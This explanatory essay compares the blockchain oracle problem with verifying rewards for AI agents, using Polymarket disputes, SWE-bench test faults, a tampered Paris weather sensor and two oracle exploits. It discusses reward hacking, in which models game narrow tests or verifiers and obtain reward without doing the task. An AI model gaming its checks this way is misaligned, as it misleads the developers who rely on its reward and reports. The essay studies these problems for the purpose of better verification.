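# The oracle problem and the verification of rewards for AI agents

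## What the oracle problem is and how an agent's reward resembles it

The oracle problem arises when an automatic system has to act on a fact it cannot observe. The name comes from blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and Ethereum. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that holds money and moves it automatically once certain conditions hold. When a condition concerns something outside the ledger, such as an election result or the rainfall in a farming district, the contract relies on a service called an oracle to report the fact, and it pays out according to the report even if the report is false.

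Developers who train AI agents are in a similar position. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. To train one, a developer gives each attempt a numerical reward and adjusts the model so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward amounts to a report that the agent did the work, and the developer's adjustment goes ahead even if that report is false.

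### Why a smart contract cannot look for itself

Thousands of computers, or nodes, keep copies of Ethereum's ledger and run the same contracts. They stay in agreement only if every node gets the same result from the same inputs. The Ethereum project's documentation page *Oracles* gives the example of a contract that reads the dollar price of ether from an ordinary web service. The price changes from one query to the next, so different nodes would compute different results and the network would no longer have a single ledger. Contracts therefore work only with data already in the ledger.

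Time adds a further obstacle because every node must be able to re-check the ledger's entire history at any later date. *The Oracle Problem*, a conference talk (Sztorc, 2017), explains this with a search engine. Anyone can confirm what a search returns today by repeating it, but they can't confirm yesterday's result that way, and by next year the company may have changed its answer or closed.

An oracle avoids both obstacles by writing the outside fact to the ledger once, so every node reads the same data. Usually, a contract sends a request to the oracle service's own contract. Computers off the chain watch for these requests, query a source and send back their answers as transactions. The oracle's contract combines the answers into one value and returns it to the first contract. Sample code on the *Oracles* page registers three reporting computers and accepts an answer once two of them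 have reported it.

After that, all the nodes agree on what the oracle reported, which is a different thing from agreeing on what happened. Secure code further down the line does not close the gap. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, gives the example of a currency exchange: a contract without a single bug may let two strangers swap currencies safely, but the exchange rate still has to come from an oracle. The point can be put exactly. If a contract pays whenever the report reads "yes", then

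P(payment | the event did not happen) = P(report of "yes" | the event did not happen).

The right-hand side has no term for the contract's code, so better code prevents other errors, such as a payment to the wrong address, but does not affect this one.

Cryptography can show that data came from a named source (authenticity) and that nobody altered it on the way (integrity), but not that the source was right. Oraclize, an early oracle service, first called its proof of unaltered delivery an "honesty proof", but soon renamed it because the service could not control whether the source was reliable.

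The person who would gain from a false report also has a reason to pay for one. In Sztorc's example, two people bet on the Brexit referendum with £1,000 in the pot, and a third person, Charles, breaks the tie if they disagree. Once the result is known, the loser could offer Charles anything up to £1,000 to report the opposite. The loser is the beneficiary of a false report, the party who gains if the system accepts it. Charles is the attester, the one who vouches for the fact. Sztorc regards this temptation as inherent to the problem, because whoever controls the report gives up at least the amount of money that depends on it if they report honestly.

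### Where the word comes from

*Before Ethereum. The Origin and Evolution of Blockchain Oracles* (Caldarelli, 2023) traces the first oracle to an idea for a will, drawing on interviews with early Bitcoin developers. One of them, Mike Hearn, started a wiki page on Bitcoin contracts in May 2011 and later added the example of a grandfather who leaves bitcoins to a grandson. Releasing the money would require the grandson's signature and a second signature from a server that signs only when it finds that the grandfather has died. On 25 July 2011 Hearn explained on the page that "as Bitcoin nodes cannot measure arbitrary conditions, we must rely on an 'oracle'".

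Hearn told Caldarelli that the word "oracle" was a metaphor with a history in cryptography, and likened the idea to a "random oracle", an imaginary black box that cryptographers use in proofs. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, had already raised doubts about outside data, because nodes that saw different values could split the chain. Another early developer, Gavin Andresen, called the use of oracles "cheating" but conceded that the interesting contracts all seemed to need them.

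Software testing uses "test oracle" in an unrelated sense, for whatever a tester uses to judge whether a program behaved correctly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) uses "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of defining correct behaviour in ambiguous, open-ended cases. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats the reward function of an agent benchmark as a test oracle and checks it for faults like any other program. So when a paper on agents mentions an oracle, it usually means a grading program rather than anything related to blockchains.

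### How an agent earns a reward

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks, describe how the training works. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code or clicking buttons. It attempts the task, and a grader, or verifier, scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The verifier may be a set of tests that a repaired program must pass, a comparison with a reference spreadsheet, or an AI judge, a second language model that marks the work against a list of criteria. An agent may also work for a fee, in which case the reward is a payment instead of a score, and the verifier's result determines whether the client pays.

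Training uses only the verifier's verdict. The blog essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that a verifier that checks only for the right answer cannot distinguish an answer the agent worked out from one it copied from an answer key. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model obtains reward without doing the intended task, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees stated the minimum standard as "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents, warns that wrong rejections, as well as wrong acceptances, can spoil an evaluation or make a training run collapse.

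How hard the verdict is to get right depends on the task. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on reinforcement learning (training by reward), starts from sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Mathematics can be like this as well. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) cites Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof by fixed rules. The developer runs Lean and has the answer, with no reporter to believe. (Whether the formal statement matches the question somebody meant to ask is another matter.)

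When a task's result lies in the world, the agent's own record of its work does not contain the answer. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent edits a website's sign-up pages to bring in more users. Many different edits might help, and no single test settles whether one did, so the experiment counts sign-ups separately, in a store that the agent cannot reach. The visitors are simulated, though, and a formula calculates their probability of signing up from four properties of the finished site, such as the length of the text and the number of steps. The paper calls this measure ungameable because the agent can neither write to it nor influence it by describing its work favourably. This protects the count against alteration but does not establish that real visitors behave as the formula predicts. Oraclize's renamed proof left the same gap.

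An agent's work is harder to verify when the task is long. A long-horizon agent works for hours or days before anyone judges the result, and by then there is more to inspect and more of it has happened outside the sealed computer. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying it. They point out that the first widely adopted AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. On longer tasks, they argue, checking becomes the scarce resource and competition pushes firms to deploy unchecked work. Their argument is theoretical, but it explains why a payer might knowingly act on a report that nobody has verified.

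### One path from fact to payment

Both systems can be described as the same sequence of steps, and so can two older ones, auditing and sensor networks. An auditor vouches for a company's accounts to people who cannot inspect the company. A sensor network reports physical conditions to a control room or a machine.

| Stage | Crop insurance contract | Agent improving a sign-up page | Company audit | River sensors |
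|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Rainfall on the fields | Whether more people sign up | What the company owns and owes | Height of the river |
| Observation | Weather stations measure rain | A program counts sign-ups | Auditors inspect records and sample the stock | Gauges measure the water |
| Report | Oracle computers post readings | Each check returns a score | Staff write up findings | Each gauge transmits a value |
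| Combination | Median or majority of readings | Weighted total of scores | One overall opinion | Average without the outliers |
| Decision | Contract compares rain with a threshold | Verifier sets the reward | Bank judges the loan | Program compares level with an alarm mark |
| Consequence | Payout to the farmer | Training update or fee | Bank releases the money | Floodgate closes |

An error at any stage passes to the stages below it, and a check at one stage may not catch errors at another. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, treats the authenticity of an agent's record and the correctness of its work as separate things to verify, since a genuine log can record bad work. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating agents, applies the distinction between observation and report by marking nine fields of each imported run as observed, inferred or unavailable. It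 runs a scoring program only where the fields that program needs were observed.

The river gauges are included partly as a contrast. Most of their errors come from mud and worn parts rather than from anyone with a stake in the reading. The farmer, the company's managers and the agent under training all benefit if a particular report is accepted.

### The argument by analogy

The case for applying the blockchain literature to agents' rewards can be stated in four lines.

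1. The payer acts on a report of a fact that it cannot check cheaply for itself.
2. Someone who gains from a particular report can influence that report.
3. The consequence is automatic or hard to undo.
4. So the arrangement is only as sound as the report.

Premise 1 is a matter of degree. It holds for rainfall and sign-ups, but not for a Lean proof, which the developer can re-check. It also fails on a blockchain when the condition is a valid signature or an account balance, because every node can check those.

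Premise 2 may hold more strongly for agents than for bettors. Sztorc's losing bettor has to find Charles and bribe him, whereas an agent that benefits from the verdict already produces much of the verifier's evidence in its normal work, by writing the code, files and closing summary.

The blockchain case is stronger on premise 3. A completed transfer is normally permanent. When a thief drained The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, in 2016, reversing the theft required splitting the chain. A training update is just as automatic, and once it has spread through a model's weights, nobody can isolate the effect of one false reward. But the developer can return to an earlier saved copy of the model, losing only the training done since.

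The conclusion follows wherever the three premises hold, whether or not a blockchain is involved. Applying a blockchain remedy to agents is riskier, because the remedy may depend on a feature of blockchains that the premises don't cover.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) explicitly applies the term "oracle problem" to AI agents. The paper proposes that agents hold wallets and trade with one another on blockchains. In a short passage headed "The Oracle Problem 2.0", Xu asks how an agent could prove to a contract that it had delivered a parcel or maintained a piece of infrastructure. Xu argues that existing oracle services rely on human operators or trusted third parties, and fail where the verifier may itself be an automated system without legal recourse. The passage calls for new kinds of oracle but does not design one. It is about payment for finished tasks, and Xu does not extend it to the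 rewards used in training. An online forum question, *Crypto ‘oracle protocols’ for AI alignment with real-world data?*, asks instead whether oracle services could supply AI systems with reliable input data.

### Whether a better AI model would remove the problem

The journal version of Caldarelli's paper, *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025), answers "clearly no", though it adds that AI can help to mitigate the problem. Caldarelli reasons that a blockchain keeps data intact once they are on the chain, but whether they were true on arrival is an epistemological question, one about knowledge, which better engineering of the chain cannot settle. An AI model cannot settle it either, because it infers its answer from news reports, price feeds or sensor readings that it cannot certify by itself. If those are false, the model produces a well-reasoned but false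 report. Users must also trust the model itself, even though it may answer the same question differently on two occasions, crafted inputs can mislead it, and outsiders cannot easily follow how it reached a result. Its answer must still reach the chain through an oracle, so AI adds a dependency without removing any of the existing ones.

The paper also reports a result that sounds more encouraging. Researchers at the oracle company Chainlink had GPT-4 settle past questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on how events will turn out, and it resolved up to 89% of 1,660 cases correctly. It did best where official data existed, as with sports results. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence of what current models could do. Caldarelli's argument about inputs does not depend on this result. A stronger model can look for independent sources and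 notice contradictions between them, which lowers the risk of error, but every source it consults is one more thing to trust. The argument therefore shows that some trust will always be needed, but it does not establish how small that amount can become, which is what matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on such a system.

The same reasoning applies to an AI judge of an agent's work. If the judge reads only the agent's account, errors in the account will mislead it, however intelligent it is. Running the finished program provides new evidence that doesn't depend on the account. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks checks that execute code or measure a physical result above learned verifiers, because a verifier that is itself a model can be gamed.

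### Four possible differences

The bettor who bribes Charles intends to cheat, but a model in training need not intend any fraud. If a shortcut happens to score well, the algorithm strengthens it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* therefore prefers to describe this as a misspecified reward, because the model found the maximum of the function its developers wrote. Penalties may then work differently. A penalty deters a schemer, but in training it is one more term in the reward, and it shapes behaviour only where the verifier detects the offence.

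A smart contract depends on outsiders for its facts, whereas the party that trains an agent usually owns the verifier and can inspect it, rewrite it or keep it secret. According to Barber and Denain, laboratories build many graders themselves and buy others from specialist vendors, in contracts that often run to six or seven figures a quarter. This control makes a bribed reporter unlikely, but it does not make the verdicts accurate. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why. An overseer rewards an action according to its estimate of the action's value. Pursuing that reward amounts to pursuing the true value only if the agent cannot predict where the overseer's estimates go wrong, which is hard to ensure even for an overseer smarter than the agent.

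A referendum happens once, while a training task can be run many times. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer can compare those attempts and audit some at random, which no oracle can do with a referendum. But more attempts also create more chances for error. If a verifier has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each failed attempt, independently of the others, the probability that it accepts at least one of 128 failures is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. Common training algorithms compare attempts at the same task, so if one failure is wrongly accepted and the other 127 score zero, that failure is the model's only example of success.

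Many oracle services require attesters to put down a deposit, which they lose if they report falsely. A model in training has no money to deposit. Xu notes that an agent cannot be shamed into compliance, or imprisoned or fined in any meaningful way, but still proposes that agents with wallets stake tokens or reputation on their work. Such an agent could lose a deposit. Whether the loss would change what it does next depends on whether its training, or the person who runs it, ties the wallet's balance to its behaviour.

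## Stating the fact: unclear rules and unclear tasks

Even if an oracle reports accurately, the payer can still get the wrong result if the question was badly worded. In the crop insurance contract, an instruction to pay the farmer "if there is a drought" doesn't define drought in terms a weather station can measure. A usable version would require payment if less than 20 millimetres of rain fell on the insured fields in June, according to the nearest state weather station's figures as published by 10 July. It would also include a rule in case the station broke down that month.

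Instructions of this kind form the specification of an attestation. They have four parts: the proposition that someone must judge true or false, the source that settles it, the deadline, and how to handle edge cases, where the rest of the wording gives no single clear answer. The deadline can include two dates, one for the event and one for the evidence of it, and the insurance contract needs both.

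A false report and a true report on a badly stated question are separate errors. Let W be the answer to the question the payer meant to ask, A the answer to the question as written, and R the report, each of them "yes" or "no". If R differs from W, then either R differs from A or A differs from W, so

P(R ≠ W) ≤ P(R ≠ A) + P(A ≠ W).

P(R ≠ A) covers false reports, and P(A ≠ W) covers bad wording. The relation is an inequality because two errors on a yes-or-no question can cancel out. Honest and well-informed attesters reduce only the false reports. If the wording supports two readings, A has no single value, and nobody can call a report false until someone chooses a reading.

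### Three disputes on Polymarket

Traders on Polymarket buy "Yes" or "No" shares in a stated event, and each share on the winning side pays one dollar. If someone challenges a proposed outcome, the question can go to a vote among holders of the token issued by UMA, an oracle service. Three of these disputes are useful here because the main evidence was public and the two sides argued mostly about what the rules meant.

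In 2025 traders on Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. "Yes" would win if he was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. On 24 June he arrived at a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, matching trousers and a collared shirt, without a tie. The BBC, the New York Post and one of Polymarket's own accounts called the outfit a suit.

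DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* quotes both sides. One member of UMA's community argued that the criteria concerned what the media believed, so the voters' own views of the outfit were irrelevant. Opponents replied that the jacket was too stylised, and that UMA had already decided a similar outfit in May was not a suit. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

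About 93% of the voting power went to "No" in the last of three votes, and the market closed that way on 8 July 2025 with $242 million traded, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. More than 57% of the trading took place in the final six days, well after the photographs had appeared, when traders were betting on how UMA's voters would interpret a word.

The dispute over Strategy, a company known for buying and holding bitcoin, concerned the deadline. Traders bet on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by June 30, 2026?* reproduces the rules of a companion market with a later date. "Yes" wins if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the title. The primary source is information from the company and the blockchain, but a consensus of credible reporting may also be used.

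On 1 June Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. According to the financial firm Galaxy (2026), the price of a "Yes" share then rose from about 10 cents to about 80, and one trader spent more than half a million dollars on roughly 700,000 shares at around 76 cents each. That afternoon Polymarket posted a note that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify", and "Yes" shares fell below one cent within seconds (Galaxy, 2026).

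The "Yes" side argued that the market should settle by the date of the sale, which the company's own filing put in May. The "No" side argued that the date of confirmation mattered, since a market cannot settle on information that did not exist at its cutoff. Galaxy, which held "Yes" shares and so had an interest in the conclusion, calls the note a retroactive rule change. Anyone can check its point about the text, which is that the deadline applies to the word "sells" and the sentence about sources has no deadline. The market nevertheless closed as "No". Two companion contracts, dated 30 June and 31 December, paid "Yes" without a dispute, and either reading would have led to that result.

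Galaxy puts the disputed contract's volume at $301 million, which overstates the money at risk because volume counts a share every time it changes hands. Earlier in the dispute, Coin Insider reported $145.1 million of volume but only roughly $14 million in dispute. On 3 July two traders sued Polymarket in New York for breach of contract and deceptive practices, as The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports.

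Longer rules did not prevent the third dispute, over whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June 2026. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), a qualifying agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. The rules excluded explicitly temporary agreements. They also required an official signing or public confirmation by both governments, according to Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*.

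Just before the deadline, the two countries announced a memorandum of understanding. It declared "the immediate and permanent end of military operations" and committed them to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Supporters of "Yes" relied on the declaration, on President Trump's statement that the deal was "now complete", and on a confirmation from Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Supporters of "No" answered that the memorandum was interim because it set a timetable for its own replacement, and that it left Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions to later talks. They added that the formal signing took place only on 17 June. That day Trump told reporters, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them."

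UMA's voters chose "Yes". While the vote was still open, more than 99% of the voting power was on that side. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports $177.37 million in trading on the 15 June contract and $478.91 million across all deadlines. Some losing bettors threatened legal action and accused voters of having bets on the outcome, a separate complaint from the one about wording.

Trump's remark and the later attacks are weaker evidence for "No" than they look. They bear on whether the peace would last, but the rules concerned what the agreement indicated, and an agreement can declare a permanent end to fighting that later resumes. The objection about the signing is stronger, but public confirmation could replace a signature, and the bettors disagreed over whether Washington had given that confirmation before the deadline. The Iran case was therefore partly a dispute about facts,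 unlike the Strategy case, in which the two sides could disagree without doubting the filing.

### The same fault in agents' tasks

An agent's task usually comes with two specifications: the instructions the agent reads, and the tests or stored answer the verifier applies, which the agent normally does not see. If the two differ, the verifier's specification determines the reward. Similarly, the traders who bought "Yes" after Strategy's filing relied on the published text and lost their money over a condition that was not in it.

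Coding benchmarks provide the best-documented cases. SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from twelve open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code, and must repair the fault. The verifier runs tests, including those the project's developers wrote to accompany their own repair. The developers had one solution in mind, so their tests may reject a different solution that works equally well.

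In August 2024 OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers per task. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. With other faults included, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample. To be cautious, it used the most severe of the three ratings for each task, so a task was counted if at least one reviewer had serious doubts about it, even if no fault was proven. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

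Even this set contained many faulty tests. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a second audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Engineers examined 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the instructions did not specify. For example, a solution to one task could pass only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

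The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks OpenAI selected because its model found them hard. It still amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, so a programmer who followed every instruction correctly might score only about 84%. A model could score higher if its training data included the original repairs, and OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of them from memory. A test that depends on an unstated name favours a model that remembers the name over one that works from the instructions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

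Tests can also accept work that the instructions rule out. If a developer asks for a repair that leaves the program's public interface unchanged, but no test checks the interface, a repair that breaks it will pass. In *UTBoost*, a 2025 paper, Yu, Zhu and colleagues looked for similar undetected errors by generating extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 submitted repairs that had wrongly passed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, also from 2025, reports a more extreme case, in which an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some customers made requests that the airline's policy did not allow, so the correct result was to leave the booking database unchanged, which an agent that never answered the customer also did.

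In training, a test that rejects correct work teaches the model to avoid a sound method or to guess at unstated details, while a test that accepts forbidden work makes the model more likely to repeat the violation. Both effects can occur without a false report in the sense defined above, because the test program accurately reports whether the tests passed.

Stored answers can become outdated. The correct answer to a question about who runs a company may change between the time someone writes the answer key and the time an agent looks it up. The verifier then penalises the agent for giving the current answer. *FreshLLMs*, a 2023 paper by Vu and colleagues, addresses this problem with a set of 600 questions. The set separates facts that never change from those that change over several years and those that change within a year, and it includes questions with false premises. Vu and colleagues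 also committed to keeping the answers current. If nobody updates the answer key, the question needs a date, such as "as of 1 March 2026". Strategy's traders were divided because the same part of the specification was missing.

Open-ended research is harder to specify because the task may be to find something new, and "new" is a vague term. Of the 24 runnable research systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examines, only 38% come with a stated method for checking novelty. The survey also discusses A-Lab, a robotic laboratory credited with making dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified the substances it made, so the number of successes depends on what evidence is required to show that a compound is the intended one.

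### Whether precise wording solves the problem

More precise rules would have prevented the Strategy dispute, which needed only one more sentence about late disclosures. Galaxy proposes that every market should state at its opening whether the event or its confirmation must meet the deadline, and what evidence counts, and that no later clarification should change these terms. It also proposes settling markets automatically, without a vote, when a filing, a price feed or a blockchain record can determine the outcome. For a coding task, the equivalent is to state in the instructions every name and format that the tests depend on. This would take little work and would have removed many of the faults OpenAI found in 2026.

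A contract can be worded exactly and still rely on a bad source. Another Polymarket contract depended on whether doge-tracker.com, a website that tracked claimed savings in US government spending, showed more than $3 billion in cuts to diversity contracts. The site did show large savings, according to Protos, but Polymarket decided that it was unreliable and refunded the losses. Following the rule would have correctly reported the website's number, but the bettors presumably cared about the actual cuts.

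Naming a source does not always prevent a dispute either. In December 2026 traders were betting on activity in the wallets that the analysis company Arkham attributes to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's inventor. Challengers contested two proposed "Yes" outcomes, and the contract was in final review on 6 December, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*. Another weakness of the Iran rules was that they explained "permanent" with words such as "lasting", which also needed interpretation. A definition avoids this problem only if it leads to something an attester can observe without much judgement.

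A rule exact enough to apply mechanically may no longer capture what people wanted to know. Polymarket could have defined a suit as a jacket and trousers of the same cloth. That would probably have favoured "Yes" in Zelensky's case, but a tracksuit would also have qualified. An agent can likewise game a narrow test by meeting it to the letter while leaving the task undone. A broader criterion, such as "a suit in the ordinary sense" or "a repair that fixes the reported problem", excludes the tracksuit and a repair that fixes nothing, but a person or AI judge must use discretion to apply it, and can make mistakes or favour one side.

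Precedent can limit this discretion without a longer rule. UMA's May decision on Zelensky's outfit made the later result fairly predictable to anyone who knew about it, and "Yes" shares never rose above 20 cents in the final stage. But Galaxy points out that such precedents are in community archives and chat threads that most traders have never seen. An unpublished marking convention for an AI judge has the same drawback, because an agent cannot follow a standard that is not in its instructions or reflected in its past rewards.

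How precise the wording should be depends partly on how often it will be used. A market is settled only once, so a rare edge case will probably never arise, but it may well come up over many attempts at a training task. Gaps in a task's wording therefore matter more than equally improbable gaps in a market's, but they are also easier to repair. A developer who discovers a bad test can correct it and score the saved attempts again, and nobody has staked money on the old version. Polymarket cannot revise a rule after trading starts without moving money from one group of holders to another. An agent working for a fee is in a position more like a trader's, since it has already done the work when the client reinterprets the order.

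Some questions will remain unclear however they are drafted, so a specification can allow a result other than "yes" or "no". UMA's voters had an "unknown" option in the Zelensky vote, though almost none of them used it, and the refund in the spending case had a similar effect. OpenAI did something comparable when it discarded doubtful tasks from SWE-bench. Such filtering tends to keep tasks that are easy to state exactly and remove the kind of vague requests that clients actually make, so a high score on the remaining tasks is weaker evidence of how an agent would handle those requests.

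## Three ways a report can be false: altered instruments, forged messages and moved prices

A precisely worded question can still get a false answer. Suppose that 31 millimetres of rain fell on the farmer's fields in June, but the crop insurance contract received a report of 12 and paid out. Someone may have tampered with the rain gauge, or sent the contract a false number under the weather station's name. Contracts that depend on prices have a further weakness, because a person with enough money can change the price itself by trading. The oracle then reports the new price correctly.

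### Authenticity and truth

A message is authentic if it comes unchanged from the source it names, and true if it matches the world. Oracles usually establish authenticity with a digital signature. The source keeps a secret number, its private key, and uses it to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key signed exactly that message. If someone alters a single digit of a price, the check fails.

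The inputs to this calculation are the message, the signature and the public key. It takes in nothing about the weather or the market, so a signed falsehood passes as easily as a signed truth. The probability that a contract acts on a false report therefore has two parts:

P(accepted and false) = P(accepted, false and not authentic) + P(accepted, false and authentic).

A working signature scheme brings the first part close to zero and leaves the second unchanged. A forger may also happen to send the correct rainfall. The contract should still reject that message, because there are no grounds for relying on it.

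### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket offers contracts on each day's highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026 it settled them with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport run by Météo-France, the national forecasting office. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April the readings jumped by 4°C and 5°C, and both times the jump set the day's maximum, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On 15 April the temperature reading reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time.

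The two contracts together drew roughly $1.4 million in bets, and each had more than double the usual volume. One account staked $735 on 21°C for 6 April and won nearly $14,000, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. (*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, gives 22°C for both the reading and the winning bet.) NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that on 15 April a trader made $21,398 in profit on a $119 stake. This appears to be the bet Insurance Journal describes, which was against 18°C being the day's highest temperature. Each winning share pays a dollar, so the trader paid about half a cent per share, a price that implies roughly a 1 in 180 chance of winning.

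A temperature of 22°C is plausible for April. The station's official record sheet, data.gouv.fr's *Fiche climatologique*, gives an average daily high of 15.8°C for the month and a record of 28.6°C. The case for tampering depends on how fast the temperature rose and where. Bubblemaps, an analytics firm that NPR cites, found no similar jump at any other station in the area. Météo-France told DL News that it had filed a complaint with the airport's gendarmerie based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor's data. The winnings are weaker evidence, because people occasionally win bets at long odds, though Bubblemaps noted that the $119 stake was 20 times the trader's usual one.

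It is still unknown how anyone might have done it. Members of weather and betting forums suggested a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurance policies, considered a portable heat source feasible. Neither Météo-France's statement nor the gambling regulator's later one identifies a cause. The regulator's statement, ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (17 July 2026), says that weather sensors "may have been hacked". It says the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to OFAC, the national office for combating cybercrime, but it names no suspect. It adds that the affair showed that Polymarket did not check the identity of its French and European users, and it announces an order to French internet providers to block the site.

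If the hairdryer theory is right, the thermometer was working and correctly measured air that somebody had heated. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026), which deals with soil carbon measurements, calls this source manipulation and describes the result as "a true reading of an engineered reality". In its example, drying out a site shifts the readings of every sensor there, so the soil seems to hold more carbon than it does. For the people betting on the temperature in Paris, it made little difference whether somebody had altered the thermometer or heated the air around it. Either way, the reading beside the runway was no longer evidence of how warm the city had been.

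It does matter for the choice of a remedy, because a better-built or more frequently calibrated thermometer would also have recorded the heated air. "Weather stations are designed to measure the atmosphere, not to resist deliberate interference," Hallali told DL News. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the same readings for take-offs and landings, but they don't normally profit from a false one. The bets gave strangers a reason to falsify the data. Hallali spotted the anomaly quickly because his company certifies policies tied to that station, including some that, like the crop insurance contract, pay out automatically when a reading meets a stated condition.

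On 19 April Polymarket began settling its Paris contracts with data from another airport, Le Bourget. That removed the suspect station, but the payout still depended on a single site. The sums at stake are growing. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that weather trading on Kalshi, a rival prediction market, is on course for $1.1 billion a year, and that Kalshi will verify some of these markets with data from The Weather Company. Changing the supplier makes tampering harder only if several instruments contribute to each figure, or if somebody compares the figure with those of neighbouring stations before the market pays out.

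### Messages that the contract should have rejected

In the Paris case, the data probably reached Polymarket exactly as the station had recorded them. Two thefts in July 2026 happened at a later stage, between the data source and the contract.

Bonzo Lend makes loans on a public ledger called Hedera. A borrower deposits one token as collateral and may then borrow others, up to a limit that depends on the price an oracle reports for the collateral. On 10 July an attacker deposited tokens worth a few dollars and borrowed about $9.05 million. A contract belonging to Supra, the oracle company, was supposed to check the signature on each new price, but a fault let it accept a price that had an invalid signature and was about twelve orders of magnitude too high. The attacker did not steal a key or break the cryptography, according to Bonzo's preliminary incident report, summarised in The Block's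 *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026).

A correct price arrived 45 minutes later, and Bonzo suspended lending five minutes after that. Supra then repaired the faulty contract. A second person had borrowed about $1 million while the false price was in effect but promised to return it, so Bonzo left that sum out of its total. According to QuillAudits, a company that sells security reviews, Hedera said that Bonzo's own contracts had worked exactly as designed.

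Five days later Ostium lost $23.75 million. Ostium is an exchange where people trade on the prices of currencies, shares and commodities without owning them. Assets such as Apple shares and gold bars do not trade on a blockchain, so its contracts need outside prices. As defiprime's *The Ostium Exploit* explains, the contract receives a signed price report when a trader opens or closes a position. The attacker gained access to Ostium's off-chain computers and used them to submit false bitcoin prices. These made losing or neutral positions look profitable, and the contract paid the profits from a pool funded by outside investors.

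QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026) describes the false reports as validly signed. The signature check therefore worked correctly, since it tests only whether the right key signed a report, not whether the person using the key was entitled to. The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026) relays Ostium's own post-mortem, which found no evidence of a flaw in the contracts or of a breach of the shared keys that govern them. Automatic monitoring stopped further withdrawals. Ostium moved to a new production environment with updated security controls and reopened trading on 23 July. Traders kept their collateral, and the company promised the investors in the pool a separate recovery plan.

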